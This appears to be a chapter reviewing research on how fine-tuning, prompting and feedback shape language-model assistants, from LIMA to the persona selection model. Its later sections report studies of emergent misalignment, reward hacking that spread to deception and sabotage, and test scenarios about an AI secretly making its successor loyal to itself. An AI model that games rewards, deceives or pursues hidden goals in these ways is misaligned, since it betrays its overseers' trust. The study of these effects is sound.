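In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the questions as much as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

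Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as better or equally good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so the comparison doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same base model on 52,000 demonstrations.

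The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not change how helpful ChatGPT rated the answers. Leaving out the quality filters lowered the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

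LIMA did depend on some feedback. Its Stack Exchange answers were the top answers to their questions, each with a score of at least 10 from the site's users. The researchers also chose the final version of the model by hand, based on its answers to 50 prompts. They couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop training, because the model got worse at predicting Stack Exchange text it hadn't seen while its own answers got better.

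LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but it recommended a sedating medicine to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog.

A more serious criticism is that judges may notice style more than ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. The researchers also found that 100 examples corrected most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more.

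The maths copy also learned by imitation, so this result counts against small, general sets of demonstrations, not against imitation itself. It also doesn't show whether the extra examples taught the model new mathematics or made it use what it knew more reliably. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the dispute has lasted partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. After post-training, far shorter programs could get the same strong performance out of two small open models.

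### Three examples in a prompt

Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is a purer test of what pretraining provides. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023; a different Lin from the one behind TruthfulQA) began by measuring how much post-training changes a model's output. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, then compared each token with the base model's predictions given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Names and facts mostly stayed the same, and the tokens that differed most were words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone or introduce a warning or refusal.

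However, the base model had the chat model's text to continue at every step, and on its own it would soon have written something else. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, 20 tokens in a row would match only 0.6% of the time. A single changed token can also turn an answer into a refusal. The agreement on facts includes errors, because a wrong date counts as unchanged if both models favour it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that the ability to reason at length may be less superficial than these earlier token comparisons implied.

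Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example questions and answers. GPT-4 scored most of the resulting answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | With the prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

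With a plain template and no examples, Llama 2 70B scored 3.33. The three examples therefore made up the whole difference between the base model and the chat model in GPT-4's ratings. But the researchers had modelled the examples on the friendly, numbered answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the examples copied a style that feedback had helped to produce. The researchers also warn that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require further training.

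The result held up less well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. In all nine comparisons, the post-trained model had a higher average than the base model with the prompt. The difference was small for Llama 2 70B and the version of Mistral 7B in the original study, but Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after post-training. Most of the shortfall was on follow-up questions. With the prompt, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the post-trained version scored 8.96 and 9.03. The prompt's three examples contained no follow-up questions, and adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

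Some of the prompt's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero and penalized repeated tokens to prevent loops. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the post-trained model did well at every setting. Fine-tuning had evidently made poor continuations less likely, so the sampling settings were no longer needed to avoid them.

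The model also learned more than tone from the examples. When Zhao and colleagues paired the answers in six examples with the wrong questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Fine-tuning on a small set of good examples gave about the same first-turn scores as putting them in the prompt, but much better second-turn scores.

### Labelling the training text

Filtering bad text out of the pretraining data reduces toxicity, but the model also learns less. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a way to keep the bad text without having the model imitate it. A program scored every sentence in the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and the model learned to predict the text and markers together. To get an answer, the researchers started the output with the "good" marker.

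The objective is still prediction, and the model never gets a score for its own writing. But the markers come from a judge, so this is imitation steered by feedback. Let g(x) be the probability that the judge marks a text x as good. A perfect predictor that continues from the "good" marker writes x with probability

p(x | good) = p(x) g(x) / Σ p(y) g(y)

where the sum runs over every possible text y. RLHF's target has the same form, with exp(r/β) in place of g(x). In the earlier misconception example, suppose the judge marks the misconception as good 10% of the time, the right answer 90% and "I don't know" 50%. The right answer's share then rises from 30% to 64%, and the misconception's falls from 50% to 12%. Labelling has no setting like β for raising the right answer's share further, so the judge's reliability limits the improvement, but there is also less danger of pushing a flawed score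 too hard.

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with filtering and three other methods, using models with 124 million parameters trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Scores came from a toxicity classifier, a program that detects personal information and a checker of Python style. Labelling gave the best overall balance between improving these scores and preserving ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on most tests, though not on programming problems.

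Labelling the text from the start also helped. A model that had labels throughout training scored 0.0013 for leaking personal information. Models trained normally at first scored 0.0018 when labels were introduced for the last half of the data, and 0.0023 when they were introduced for only the last tenth. The researchers argue that it is better never to learn a bad habit than to unlearn it later. But the models that got labels late also got fewer of them, so the amount of feedback could explain part of the difference.

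This experiment doesn't show that labelling is better than RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They also scored the finished models with the same programs that had labelled the text, so a model that learned a program's mistakes would have scored well for repeating them. When another model searched for prompts that provoked bad output, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds.

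### Adding text about well-behaved AI systems

A model that imitates human text also imitates what people write about AI, and much of that is about machines that deceive or overthrow their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They removed nearly all such text from one model's training data. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision and chose badly for one model and well for the other.

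They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The base models chose the bad action this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
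|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers suggest that a model that has never read about such decisions has little idea why one of the actions is harmful, while many of the added documents describe an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it.

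Most of the effect remained after post-training. The researchers gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training also worked, and a developer could do this to an existing model.

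In the test, the model only chooses between two written options. Its choice shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what it does in a long task with real tools. The post-training data mostly covered misuse and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking, so the comparison probably understates what feedback aimed at those risks could do. The average score on seven benchmarks of other abilities fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues describe as minimal, but scores on two of the benchmarks fell by 11 points in the model that had the documents throughout. The models that wrote the documents, including GPT-5 Mini, had themselves been post-trained, so earlier feedback probably helped shape what they wrote.

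### The persona selection model

If stories about AI can change how an assistant behaves, the assistant may partly be a character that the model has learned from its text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and acknowledge that others, including Andreas, proposed it earlier. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mainly interact with that character. A training example therefore makes one answer more likely and also provides evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

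The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

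The mixture-of-writers account explains both results. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the Assistant is malicious. If a malicious programmer would slip in a security flaw half the time and a careful one 1% of the time, each flawed program multiplies those odds by 50. After three flawed programs, the odds are 12.5 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user asked for the flaw, a helpful programmer would supply it too, so the example gives almost no evidence about the Assistant's character.

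Given these numbers, a perfect predictor would need only a few examples, but GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 and still gave mostly normal answers. One reason may be that careless programmers also write insecure code, without wishing to harm anyone. The model may also do this kind of inference only roughly.

The same thing can happen under feedback. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. Telling the models in training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the deception and sabotage. So a faulty reward may do more than make one bad behaviour more likely, because it can change which character the model plays.

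Marks and colleagues also point to odd things assistants have written. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that. But because the opening words called for a secret goal, the example shows only that the model took one from writing about AI takeover, not that it already had one.

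The evidence from inside the models is stronger, because researchers could change an internal feature and see what happened. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, they found a pattern of activity they named the toxic persona. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

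### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. Critics illustrate this view with a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters. For example, if training rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of the characters aimed to hold anyone's attention.

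Two observations count against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. First, in one experiment, a user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 must do, one that it tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid. The user's sentence stops just before the result, and the model completes it. In one case, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base version usually gave the two results about equal probability. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected its predictions about something outside the Assistant's control. Second, post-trained models contain some features that their base versions lack, though in one study these were under 1% of the total.

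Models also make mistakes that no human character would make, such as denying that 3 + 5 is 8 and then correcting themselves. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to play the Assistant and failing, like an actor given contradictory directions. They may be right, but their account is hard to refute if it counts human-like behaviour as support and explains other behaviour as poor acting.

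The pretraining experiment only partly supports their claim that text about badly behaved AI makes the finished assistant worse and text about well-behaved AI makes it better. The good examples did help. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples throughout pretraining, the model chose the bad action less often after post-training than the ordinary model did. Only bad examples added later did lasting harm. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Adding good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, although one might expect a model with a firmer idea of a good Assistant to resist it.

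### What models lose

Margaret Li and colleagues found in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) that RLHF models are worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. This suggests that post-training does more than select a character, since selection alone should leave a model able to predict other text as well as before. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the models planning ahead in a limited way. A model's different answers to the same prompt tend to share certain phrases, which keep a long answer coherent, and the model gives too little probability to documents without them.

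This shows that post-training changes the predictor, but feedback may not be the cause. LIMA, which had no reinforcement learning, also got worse at predicting text as its answers improved. A model can lose some accuracy at predicting text and still behave like a predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat layout, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might.

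Feedback has a clearer effect on variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF models did better on unfamiliar prompts, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. Selecting a character should reduce variety somewhat, since one person writes in fewer ways than a crowd. But supervised fine-tuning also selects an assistant character, so the additional loss probably occurs because a weak KL penalty gives RLHF a narrow target.

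### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only reweighted the base model's answers, it couldn't add solutions that the model would never write. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when k was large, often in the hundreds.

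For example, suppose there are 100 problems. The base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 of them and no chance on the rest. After training, the model has an 80% chance on each of 70 and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 or 5 on average and the trained model solves 56. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all 90, while the trained model solves only 70. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems it could solve. Their evidence suggests that models gained new abilities through imitation, while feedback selected among abilities they already had.

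Other researchers soon disputed this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, argues that most experiments stop too early. After much longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Failure in a limited number of attempts can't prove that a base model would never succeed, but a solution it would reach once in a billion attempts has no practical use.

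Evidence from other kinds of training is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn forms of encryption that are rare in pretraining text, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability they had lacked. Reward can in principle create abilities, since networks that started with random parameters and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. But a language model has already learned so much in pretraining that reusing existing abilities is usually easier than learning new ones. Marks and colleagues expect this to become less true as developers use more computing power for post-training, though they had not noticed their account becoming worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.
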